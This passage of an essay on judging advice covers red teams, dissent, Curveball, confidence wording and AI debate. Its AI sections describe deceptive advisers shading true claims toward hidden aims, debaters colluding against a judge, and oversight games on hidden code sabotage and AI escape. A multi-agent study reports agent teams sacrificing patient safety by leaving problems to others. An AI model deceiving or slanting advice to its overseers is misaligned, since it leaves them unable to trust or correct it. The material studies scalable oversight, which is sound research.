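In April 2007 Israel showed the United States photographs of a building at Al Kibar, in eastern Syria, that looked like a North Korean nuclear reactor, and asked President Bush to bomb it. A CIA task force agreed with the Israelis. In *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, Zenko recounts from interviews with senior officials that the intelligence chiefs wanted more certainty because they had been badly wrong about Iraq, so they brought in two red teams that had not seen the evidence before.

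One team was a private analyst with a top-secret clearance, who was asked to prove that the building was a reactor. He had the pictures but did not know where the building was. Within a few days he told the officials, "That's a North Korean reactor." The other team came from WINPAC, the CIA centre whose analysts had defended Curveball. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told them to prove that the building was something else. They spent a week considering chemical weapons, missiles and a vanity project of the Syrian president. The alternative that best fitted the evidence was that Syria had built a fake reactor, perhaps because it wanted someone to bomb it.

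A failed search like this can be strong evidence if the searchers are good enough. Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that the building is not a reactor. A capable team would find a convincing alternative 80 per cent of the time if the building is something else, and 10 per cent of the time if it is a reactor. If the team finds none, the chance that the building is something else falls to about 2.4 per cent. If the team's 80 per cent success rate were 20 per cent instead, the chance would fall only to 9 per cent.

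The exercise could not provide independent evidence that the pictures were authentic, because both teams relied on the same ones. Officials had also told each team what to conclude, so the private analyst's "yes" is less impressive than it would be if he had been free to say no.

The red teams helped the officials judge whether the building was a reactor separately from whether it belonged to a weapons programme. Hayden had high confidence in the first claim but low confidence in the second, because nobody had found a plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel. Bush declined to bomb the building, and Israel destroyed it that September. The International Atomic Energy Agency later concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. American officials used red teams again before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad.

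### Assigned and sincere dissenters

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether people respond differently to a devil's advocate and to someone who sincerely disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one experiment, in which each participant discussed a compensation case with people whose arguments the researchers had scripted. The participant favoured low compensation, and two of the others agreed. A third either agreed too, argued for high compensation as their own opinion, or made exactly the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

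*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) measured how many solutions people produced and how good they were. It compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to agree with the assigned position, and one known to disagree with it. The sincere dissenter had a better effect than any of the advocates. So an advocate's belief in the argument didn't help much when the others knew it had been assigned. The head of Ipcha Mistabra may have had the same difficulty, however sincere he was. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending, and that a sincere dissenter can free others to think for themselves even when the dissenter is wrong.

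An experiment with 201 employees and managers produced a similar result. Groups of three whose members really disagreed were better at avoiding one-sided information than groups that used a devil's advocate.

Assigned criticism may still help groups examine their assumptions. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer than groups using dialectical inquiry, in which people debate two opposing plans, but produced better assumptions. The comparison did not include sincere dissent, and none of these experiments measured whether anyone predicted an attack correctly.

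An agency can't order someone to disagree sincerely, but it can look for people who already do. A manager could privately ask every analyst for a probability before a meeting, then have whoever is furthest from the average speak first. A permanent devil's advocate could state in each note how likely he thinks its argument is to be right. If he usually wrote 5 per cent and one day wrote 40, readers would know that he wasn't objecting only because his job required it.

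### Challenging an AI adviser

A human red cell can usefully test an AI system's advice to arm an ally against a neighbour that might invade. It can ask whether the advice is aimed at preventing an invasion this year when ministers care about the next ten years, since officials know at least as much as the system about what they want. It can also ask whether the advice assumes that the ally's government will survive. Finally, it can reason as the neighbour would. If the neighbour knows that the ministry usually follows the system's advice, it might move brigades to the border just to trigger a recommendation that divides the ministry from its other allies.

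The red cell may be unable to find a mistake in the reasoning from those assumptions to the recommendation, which would put it in the same position as the weak team in the reactor example, or a worse one. If it would find a convincing objection one time in ten whether or not the reasoning was sound, ministers would learn nothing about the reasoning when it found none. It may also reject good reasoning, as an Israeli red cell might have done in 1973 if an adviser had said that Sadat would start a war he did not expect to win.

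Only a comparable reasoner can properly redo such an analysis. In practice that means another AI system, which may share the first one's mistakes. Telling the second system to attack the advice adds another problem, because a capable model can write a persuasive case against almost anything. It would be better to give it only the raw evidence and no side to argue. A different approach is to have AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

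Officials can still use Hayden's instruction by asking a second system for the best explanation for the brigades other than an invasion. If it suggests an exercise, they can ask how much fuel an exercise would need and find out how much the brigades have brought.

### When AI agents review one another

An organisation might hope that a team of AI agents would catch its own mistakes if the agents criticised each other's work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in this scenario if missed. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the researchers could see which goal the agents sacrificed.

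A single agent usually protected patients better than a team of eight coders and a project manager running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. On other tasks, however, the gap did not grow steadily with the model's ability. When agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points.

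Srinivasan and colleagues tried having separate reviewers, fellow coders or the manager approve each piece of work. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only some models. Naming one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and permission to change any part of it, worked better, though results still varied across models. The most reliable arrangement combined the safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

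The table shows the average gain over the basic team in the share of sepsis cases caught. The last column shows how much of the gain remains after allowing for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over basic team | Gain after allowing for those actions |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
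| Team with safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

Most of the lead's benefit seems to come from getting agents to test the whole program and act on what they find. In the basic team, agents tended to leave problems outside their own assignments to others. The document worked differently, apparently by making the agents more cautious. The evidence for this explanation is weaker on the news task. The AI model that labelled the agents' behaviour had also been given each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels.

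The experiment measured how agents balanced safety against cost, not whether they could find a subtle error in a better reasoner's argument. But it suggests that reviewers need both responsibility for the result and the power to change it. The head of Ipcha Mistabra could write to every decision-maker in Israel but could not order troops to move. A ministry that takes advice from AI could make one official responsible for ensuring that someone has tested that advice, and let the official delay the decision until then. This could stop people from assuming that someone else had checked, but it could not make the checkers better at following the argument.

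## Letting AI advisers argue before a human judge

An official who cannot find the mistake in an AI system's argument could ask an equally capable system to look for it. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either decides which answer is right. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Both methods are forms of scalable oversight, and both assume that people can judge arguments they could not have made.

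### How a debate could expose an error

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI. Two AI systems see the same question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a human judge picks the winner. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the researchers accept that only experiments can show where this is true.

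"AI safety via debate" compares the judge to a beginner watching two masters play the board game Go. The beginner cannot tell whether an opening move is good. But if one master plays it and another plays the best replies, the beginner can see who won by counting the score at the end.

One of their mathematical examples shows how the judge can expose a false claim with only some addition and one small test. Suppose a system gives a false figure for the number of primes below a million. The judge can't count them, so he asks for separate figures for the lower and upper halves of the range. The two must add up to the total, so at least one is also false, and the opponent finds the false one and points it out. The first system then has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check for himself.

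The method works here because when a total is false, at least one of its parts is always false too, and the opponent can find it. Many arguments can't be divided this way. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes a problem in earlier debates between people. The debater defending the wrong answer built a long, complicated argument that the honest debater could not refute briefly. If an adviser gives 60 linked reasons for arming an ally, its opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to say which reason is flawed.

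### Experiments from 2018 to 2024

Irving and colleagues tested debate on a program that recognised handwritten digits from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two competing agents chose the pixels. Later researchers had human judges answer questions about long stories that only the debaters could read. Debates of one or two turns did not help, but Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found that longer debates between people, in which the judge could interact with the debaters, led to more correct verdicts than consultancy. In 2024 Khan and colleagues got a similar result with AI debaters. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer alone. Hiding a story gives the debaters only an access advantage, because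 the judge could have answered the question alone after reading it. The hidden-story experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether debate helps a judge who has the whole file but cannot follow the reasoning.

Consultancy may also work better in practice than it did in these experiments, because experimenters usually made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. A real adviser would normally defend the answer it believed.

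### An experiment with 507 people

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent test with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Instead of hiding texts, they chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. For each subject they wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of every debate, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges were paid volunteers who agreed not to look anything up.

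Each person first chose between two general statements, for example, that people have or have not built working supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues wanted about half to start with the correct belief, so when the split was uneven, a program removed people at random from the larger group. Each person then chose between two specific statements, gave a confidence from 0 to 100, read the debate or questioned the consultant, and answered again.

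The table shows how often judges were right before and after each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Judges | Right before | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a new question on the same subject | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 57.1% |
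| Debate, then a majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only debate and the two kinds of voting produced statistically significant gains. After debate, 19 people changed from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 changed the other way. Confusion is unlikely to explain this, because 35 per cent of those who began wrong switched, compared with 11 per cent of those who began right. Under consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73, more than it did after a debate. An official who questions a single persuasive adviser may therefore become more confident without becoming better informed.

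The evidence that debate makes people accurate is much weaker. With 92 judges, a final score of 57.6 per cent is close enough to 50 that random guessing could have produced it. The debate group also happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. People who started with the wrong general belief went from 20 to 44 per cent correct, which is still worse than guessing at random.

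Carro and colleagues formed the groups of three afterwards, from people in three of the experiments who had read the same debate, so nobody cast a vote as part of a group. About 59 per cent of people in those experiments were right after reading. If three such people make independent mistakes, a majority of them will be right about 63 per cent of the time, which is almost exactly what the majority vote achieved. Weighting the votes by confidence got two more groups right out of 72. Confidence was still somewhat informative, since people who reported at least 75 after a debate were right 74 per cent of the time. Talking the debate over with other people added nothing.

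The debaters' instructions may have made the lies easier to spot. Whoever defended a false statement also had to defend the false general belief behind it. In a debate about American policy in the 1970s, one side had to maintain that nobody had built reliable supersonic airliners, while the other could mention Concorde. A deceptive adviser free to choose its own lie would pick one that was harder to refute. The questions were also about facts that the judges could have looked up in an encyclopedia. No expert checked the statements, and no comparison group read a plain, neutral answer.

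Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 went from 85 to 90 per cent correct after reading the debates, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 85 per cent of the time before reading any debate. Anyone who could trust an ordinary AI model would have learned far more by simply asking it, but debate is meant for cases where nobody can assume the adviser is honest.

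### When a weaker judge gains

The experiments with AI judges give a better idea of why debate sometimes helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate could supply a reward signal, the verdicts developers use to train a model. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike most earlier debaters, the critic was free to agree. The judge could see the whole problem, so it lacked ability rather than information.

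Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three of five pairings, and showed no benefit in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions that the judge would otherwise have accepted.

Pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of merely reporting it. In one of the failed pairings, the judge did its own checking in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts under consultancy but in only 31 per cent in debate, where it tended to take the critic's word. In the successful pairings, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's. A judge in this position can become about as good as the critic, so any mistake that the critic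 shares with the adviser will probably get through.

Elasky and colleagues found that one independent criticism gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate, which would make the method much cheaper. An official could ask one system for advice, ask another for the most serious fault in it, and spend his time checking that fault. But five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and code and logic puzzles have answers that a computer can verify. Nobody yet knows whether the same conditions hold for political advice.

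Debate also seems to get less reliable as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to catch it. They rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten points in every eleven games. They then used the results to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed across a 400-point gap. In the chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still.

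| Game | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding sabotage hidden in computer code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a war game | 9.4% |

All four figures fall further as the gap widens. Every step in a chain has to work, so three steps that each work 80 per cent of the time all work only 51 per cent of the time. In the debates, stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading the judge. The estimate assumes this will still be true of models more persuasive than any Engels and colleagues tested. They also warn that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

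A bad verdict matters more in training than in a single decision. Irving and colleagues intended developers to reward the winner of each debate, hoping that systems would learn to be honest because lies kept losing. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove that for some problems each wrong verdict can lead the learner to give many wrong answers. A few wrong labels do much less damage in ordinary machine learning from labelled examples. The proof uses specially constructed problems, so the effect may not be typical. But the people who read Carro's debates gave the wrong verdict about 40 per cent of the time, so training systems on their verdicts would be risky.

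### A correct verdict and a false impression

A judge can reach the right verdict and still be misled about something else. Suppose a minister judges a debate between two AI systems about whether a neighbour's army could cross the border within a month. It could, and the system that argues this wins with true statements. That system could have won by citing the neighbour's fuel stocks or railways, but it dwelt on an ally's poor equipment and frightened generals. The minister correctly concludes that the army could cross, but also comes to believe that the ally is helpless without more weapons, which the systems never debated.

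A debater usually has many ways to win, so it can choose the one that also serves a hidden aim, through its selection of true claims, their wording or their order. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this freedom mathematically. In its model, a debater makes a long series of estimates that its opponent can challenge, and the judge overlooks small inaccuracies. The debater shades each estimate slightly and still wins. The amount the judge learns from the shading can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even though no single estimate is inaccurate enough to challenge.

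Holland and colleagues suggest looking for a consistent lean over several rounds. If a debater's errors were honest and equally likely to go either way, 70 or more out of 100 would lean in a given direction only about once in 25,000 times. This is more work for the judge and catches only persistent slanting. The judge also needs a reference to measure errors against, and a minister deciding which true facts deserve his attention has none. An opposing debater can point out that its rival left out the railways, but has little reason to if that would not help it win. Holland and colleagues did not test any of this on human judges.

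An official could ask a system that took no part in the debate to list the facts that both sides left out. If he writes down his own views before the debate, he can also check whether it changed his mind on matters it was not supposed to settle.

### When questioning gives a guarantee

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets out conditions under which a person can test a claim by questioning one adviser, with no opponent and no knowledge of how the adviser works. Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the adviser answers. The person decides in advance how much evidence is enough, and rejects the claim as soon as one check fails.

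One example is a conference organiser whose AI system says that a long schedule contains no clashes. If the schedule has 200 requirements and breaks at least one, checking a requirement at random has at least a 1 in 200 chance of revealing the problem. This guarantee is weak. If only one requirement is broken, the organiser would have to check 100 different requirements to have an even chance of finding it.

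Some claims allow much stronger checks. If a system multiplies two large tables of numbers, a person can check the answer by multiplying it by a short random list of zeros and ones, multiplying the second table and then the first by the same list, and comparing the results. This takes far less work than repeating the whole calculation. A wrong answer fails this test at least half the time, so its chance of passing five times, with a new random list each time, is at most 1 in 32.

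More checks are not always better, because people make mistakes. Suppose a person does each check correctly 98 per cent of the time, and any mistake makes a true claim fail. The claim will pass five checks 90 per cent of the time, but 20 checks only 67 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the reviewer's effort and tiredness as part of the problem. They have not measured either in people, and their simulations used only AI models.

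Questions about policy seldom meet these conditions. An official can ask why the neighbour would attack in spring, but he doesn't know how often a deceptive system would fail to give a plausible reason. Zhang and colleagues would let him use the answer to choose his next question, but not count it as evidence. He can do better by checking the facts behind the advice. Suppose a system commits to 40 statements about troops and treaties, and eight are false. If he looks up ten at random, he has only about an 8 per cent chance of finding all ten true. The system must not know in advance which ten he will pick, and the check doesn't test the guess that the system builds on those facts.

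### Chess with lying advisers

Chess is convenient for studying bad advice because computers can show afterwards which moves were good. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed building expert chess programs that would either help a player or try to make him lose, without the player knowing which. They noted that even an honest program might have to recommend moves that look good as well as being good, because the best move may look strange to a weak player.

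In 2023 members of the online forum LessWrong tried something similar with people. *Deception Chess* (2023), by an organiser called Zane, describes the first game. Alex, a weak player, faced a computer that Zane estimated was about 400 rating points stronger. Three advisers, a few hundred points stronger than the computer, discussed each move with him. Alex knew that two of them were lying but not which two.

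Alex won, but afterwards he gave one of the liars a 70 per cent chance of being the honest adviser. He had concentrated on the moves rather than the advisers. He played only moves that at least one adviser recommended, took agreement among all three as a strong sign, and avoided anything that looked risky. He could recognise many good moves he would not have thought of himself. This supports the idea that judging is easier than inventing, at least when the judge understands the subject a little.

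The liars were not very good at their job. The one Alex trusted had planned to give honest advice for most of the game and then betray him, much as Garbo earned the Germans' trust before deceiving them. But the computer played so badly that the game ended before he could. At one point he invented a danger to Alex's queen to scare him away from a strong move, but the danger was real, and the lie saved Alex from a serious mistake. Zane, the honest adviser, suggested a sacrifice that would have led to a simple win, and everyone found it suspicious.

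The player in the second game was a beginner who had trouble even with the notation for moves, and his advisers were far stronger than he was. The honest adviser warned that one capture was a horrible blunder, but time was short and the beginner made it anyway, losing his queen. He lost the game, though he later identified both liars. The player in the first game had won without knowing whom to trust. Two games prove very little, but they do show that spotting the liar and making the right decision are separate tasks.

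Even these games may have made the judge's task too easy, because a player sees during the game how earlier advice turned out. Alex noticed who had recommended a move that left him in trouble. A minister who has to decide once whether to arm an ally doesn't get this feedback before deciding.

*AI debate* (Willis, 2023) removed this advantage by using single positions. Willis wrote a debate between an honest and a deceptive adviser over one move and invited readers to choose. All three readers who gave a full answer chose the deceptive adviser's move, though Willis admitted it was only slightly worse. One of the three was a much stronger player than Willis had in mind. One reader at first favoured the honest adviser, but lost faith when it overlooked a good continuation and gave a line too long for him to follow.

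That reader also tried a second position, in which he could question both advisers. He asked detailed questions and set traps, but ended up 75 per cent confident in the liar, who had recommended a blunder. His questions had missed the one reply that refuted the move. Under Willis's rules the advisers answered only the reader and could not respond to each other, so the honest one never got the chance to point out that reply. The setup amounted to two separate consultancies. In a proper debate, the honest adviser would have chosen which point to attack, and would have known where the flaw was.

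### Two advisers and two defectors

An intelligence analyst with two defectors who contradict each other is in a position similar to a debate judge's, but worse in some ways. One side was always right in Carro's debates, whereas two defectors may both be lying or both be honest but mistaken. They have also seen different things, so they may contradict each other only because they worked in different offices, as Golitsyn and Nosenko did in the KGB. Two AI systems can read the same files and answer each other's arguments within minutes, and the judge can rerun the debate with the sides swapped.

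An analyst comparing defectors with separate careers has an advantage over a judge of AI debates, because the defectors are less likely to share the same mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of Carro's debates, and even models from different companies share many errors. If both systems wrongly believe that a neighbour will not attack in spring, neither will raise the possibility, and the minister will not hear it debated.

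Irving and colleagues point out that debate works only if the debaters can reveal evidence that cannot itself be a lie. Two people cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever uncovers it. A defector's account of a private conversation in Moscow presents the same problem, because the analyst cannot observe the conversation. The official can check an AI system's claim about what is in the ministry's files, because a simple program can confirm that a quotation is exact and show the page around it. The debaters can use the files to settle how many brigades have moved and what the treaty promises, but neither can show the minister what the neighbour's leader has decided, if the leader has decided yet.

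## Telling the decision-maker how thin the evidence is

An evaluator can judge a source correctly and still leave the decision-maker misinformed, because doubts can get lost in the conversations, memos and summaries between them. Several CIA officers doubted Curveball, but their doubts apparently did not reach Colin Powell before he used Curveball's reports in his speech to the UN Security Council.

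### How the warning about Curveball weakened

Before the CIA's meeting about Curveball in December 2002, Margaret Henoch wrote in an email that the Germans had "developed some doubts about him" and that he may have been "embellishing, a bit". She argued more forcefully at the meeting, but the official who summarised it listed five reasons to believe Curveball before mentioning "legitimate questions" about him. The WMD Commission found that the criticism became less pointed when people put it in writing and as it rose through the CIA.

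The night before the speech, the CIA's director, George Tenet, called Henoch's superior, Tyler Drumheller, for a phone number. Drumheller remembers making a last attempt to warn him by mentioning that the German reporting had problems. He says Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet says they did not discuss Curveball.

A warning about weak evidence can get lost without anyone hiding it. If four people in a chain each have an 80 per cent chance of passing it on, it reaches the end only 41 per cent of the time. The claim the evidence supports is much less likely to disappear, because it is the reason for writing the memo. The format can also make doubts easier to lose. The Commission found that the short articles in the President's Daily Brief left little room for doubts, and that their headlines left none. A series of articles on one subject also looked like growing confirmation,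 even when they all relied on the same source.

### The wording of the October 2002 estimate

American analysts described Iraq's biological weapons in increasingly certain language. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's weapons centre, judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. In September 2002 Tenet told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production. The National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) of October 2002 stated with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons, where earlier estimates had held only that it could have them. Curveball's last reports had gone out in September 2001, so the language grew more certain for another year without new reports from him.

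The NIE did not explain what "high confidence" meant. A reader could take it to mean that the weapons very probably existed, that the sources were good, or both.

The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq attributed its judgment about mobile biological weapons plants to "multiple sensitive sources". This was literally true, but it badly misled anyone who took it to mean that several well-placed people had independently described the same trailers. Curveball had provided about 100 reports, two other sources had provided one each, and the fourth source was a man from the Iraqi National Congress whom the CIA had already judged a fabricator.

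The authors also called Curveball "an Iraqi defector deemed credible". According to the Commission, they apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible, but a lay reader would take the phrase as a judgment of the man. In Admiralty code terms, readers mistook a good number, which rates the information, for a good letter, which rates the source.

A franker version might have read: "Iraq may have mobile plants. This judgment rests almost entirely on one asylum seeker, whom we have not been allowed to question. A foreign service that receives his reports finds some of his behaviour typical of fabricators." Such a warning might not have changed the decision to invade. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman cite an email in which the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraqi task force wrote that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said",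 but he still thought that he and his colleagues owed somebody "a sentence or two of warning".

### Recalling a bad report

The fabricator's report got into the National Intelligence Estimate because the Defense Intelligence Agency had never recalled it. The agency later began reissuing reports from known fabricators with a warning or a recall notice attached. That helps the next analyst who opens the file, but not the officials who have already read a paper based on the report. In 2005 the WMD Commission found that American agencies still had no electronic way to trace which reports a finished paper or briefing had used, so they could withdraw a report without being able to find the judgments that depended on it.

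Managers may also put off a recall because it is embarrassing or because they hope the source will turn out to be right. Analysts investigating in Iraq concluded by the end of October 2003 that Curveball's reporting was "all false", but the CIA did not recall it until May 2004. The agency's inspector general blamed the delay on managers who wanted the search for weapons to finish first, on attempts to question Curveball in person, and on disagreements among analysts. Waiting for better evidence was reasonable, but the CIA could have told readers in the meantime that it was reviewing his reports.

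### A British source "on trial"

Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) was more open about one doubtful source. On 11 and 23 September 2002 it sent a few very senior readers two reports that Iraq had accelerated its production of chemical and biological agents. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* describes how SIS labelled them as coming from "a new source on trial with direct access". SIS also told the prime minister, Tony Blair, to expect substantial further material from the source. The label was honest, but the promise of more material probably made the source sound better than his very short record justified.

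SIS did not let the Defence Intelligence Staff's experts on these weapons see the report, although their superiors treated it as justifying greater certainty in the dossier the government published on 24 September. Lord Butler's review, which the Iraq Inquiry quotes, concluded that the dossier therefore overstated the evidence on chemical weapons production. The experts could also have helped SIS judge the source, and the few readers who saw the words "on trial" were not the people best able to do that.

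By April 2003 SIS had lost contact with the source, but it still merged the two reports and sent them to a wider readership, attributing the information to a sub-source whom the source had quoted. After the war, SIS officers interviewed the supposed sub-source, who denied providing the information, and SIS withdrew the reports on 29 July. The Iraq Inquiry quotes an SIS officer who saw unanswered questions about "how this story could have been so wrong" but thought they were "not an issue" for readers. Those questions may have mattered to readers who had relied on the story.

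SIS had sent the original claim to the top of government within days of deciding to issue it, but news of the withdrawal took up to a year to reach the same people. SIS's chief told Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee about it in July, but the committee did not mention it in its September report. The foreign secretary, Jack Straw, learned of it in September. Blair and the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, told Parliament that they had found out only through Butler's review, which reported in July 2004.

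The dossier's best known claim, that Iraq could deploy some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes, lost its context in a different way. The original report gave an average of 20 minutes and a maximum of 45 for moving munitions into place, without specifying which munitions. The officials who drafted the assessment thought the report meant battlefield weapons but did not write this down, and some newspapers took the claim to mean ballistic missiles. An exact number of minutes had made a vague report seem precise. In *Al Qaida and the Iraqi Regime*, a chapter of his report, Butler endorses a version stating that a source "has claimed" some weapons may be deployable in that time, but that the type of weapon and the circumstances are unclear. SIS later doubted one of the people who had passed the original report on.

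### Reports from agents under Moscow's control

The CIA once withheld a much more serious doubt from its readers. The agency reviewed the damage after the 1994 arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had betrayed many of its Soviet agents. In 1995 its director, John Deutch, told Congress that the CIA had given policymakers reports from agents whom some of its officers knew or suspected to be under Moscow's control, without disclosing this.

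Without a warning that an agent may be under enemy control, readers will give his report far too much weight. Suppose a policymaker thinks a claim has an even chance of being true, and an honest agent would report it 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent if it were false. A report from an honest agent should raise the policymaker's estimate to 89 per cent. If there is a 70 per cent chance that Moscow controls the agent and would have him report the claim either way, the estimate should rise only to 56 per cent. An officer may still be tempted to leave out the warning, because readers who see it may discard everything, and a controlled agent's report can still be true. An enemy has to supply some accurate information to keep its agents believable, as MI5 did with Garbo.

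### Probability and confidence under Directive 203

Two analysts can both put the chance of an army crossing a river at 10 per cent, even though one has weighed twenty reports against each other and the other knows only that armies in this position cross about one time in ten. One good report should change the second analyst's estimate much more than the first's. Intelligence services try to convey this difference by stating their confidence in a judgment separately from its probability.

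The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the American rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts who express a probability in words must use one of the terms the directive lists.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
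| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts may not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. They should describe what affects the quality of their sources, including access, motive, possible bias, whether anyone has validated them, and the risk of deception. ODNI strongly encourages a summary of which sources matter most to the main judgments. Analysts should also separate reported information from their own assumptions, and explain what would follow if an important assumption proved wrong. Under these rules, the 2002 estimate would have had to include much more about Curveball.

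Directive 203 does not define high, moderate or low confidence. In a study completed in 2019, researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024) found that agencies applied different criteria. All looked mainly at the quality of the sources, but some also considered the difficulty of the question, the number of assumptions or the chance of deception. Many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The Defense Intelligence Agency had tried a clearer system in 1976 but discontinued it. That system used a percentage for the probability of a judgment and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the source material.

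The university's researchers think it makes no sense to say that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then express low confidence in that judgment. They are right if the forecast depends on poor reports, which cannot justify near certainty. But an analyst who knows only that two neighbours are peaceful can reasonably say that there will almost certainly be no invasion tomorrow, because invasions are so rare. His probability is extreme even though his sources are poor, which is one reason a reader learns so little from a single word such as "low".

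### Can graders apply the rules consistently?

ODNI grades a sample of each agency's papers against the directive's nine standards. Bishop (2024) reports in *Benchmarking Best Practices* that scores have steadily improved. This is encouraging only if different graders would give the same paper similar scores.

Marcoci and colleagues had 41 postgraduate students grade 27 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a version of ODNI's scale. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.4 is poor. The combined scores of three graders reached only 0.29. In a second experiment, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes grading a practice report in small groups, and agreement rose to 0.61, though this figure comes from only ten reports and is very uncertain. Even after this practice, graders disagreed substantially about how well a report described its sources,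 the standard that mattered most in the Curveball case.

A larger experiment gave similar results. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, gave 15 people two hours of training and had each of them grade 64 reports. Agreement was 0.37 for a single grader, 0.61 for three and 0.90 for all fifteen. ODNI has two people grade each paper and a third check their work, so its scores should be more consistent than one person's. But graders can agree and still reward the wrong things. Some participants complained that headings separating facts from assumptions earned credit even if the separation was poor. One noted that explaining a probability badly could lose a writer more marks than not explaining it at all, which would encourage analysts to explain less.

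None of the graders were working intelligence officers, and neither experiment tested whether higher-scoring reports were more accurate. The standards may make weak evidence easier to see without making the conclusions better.

### The search for Osama bin Laden

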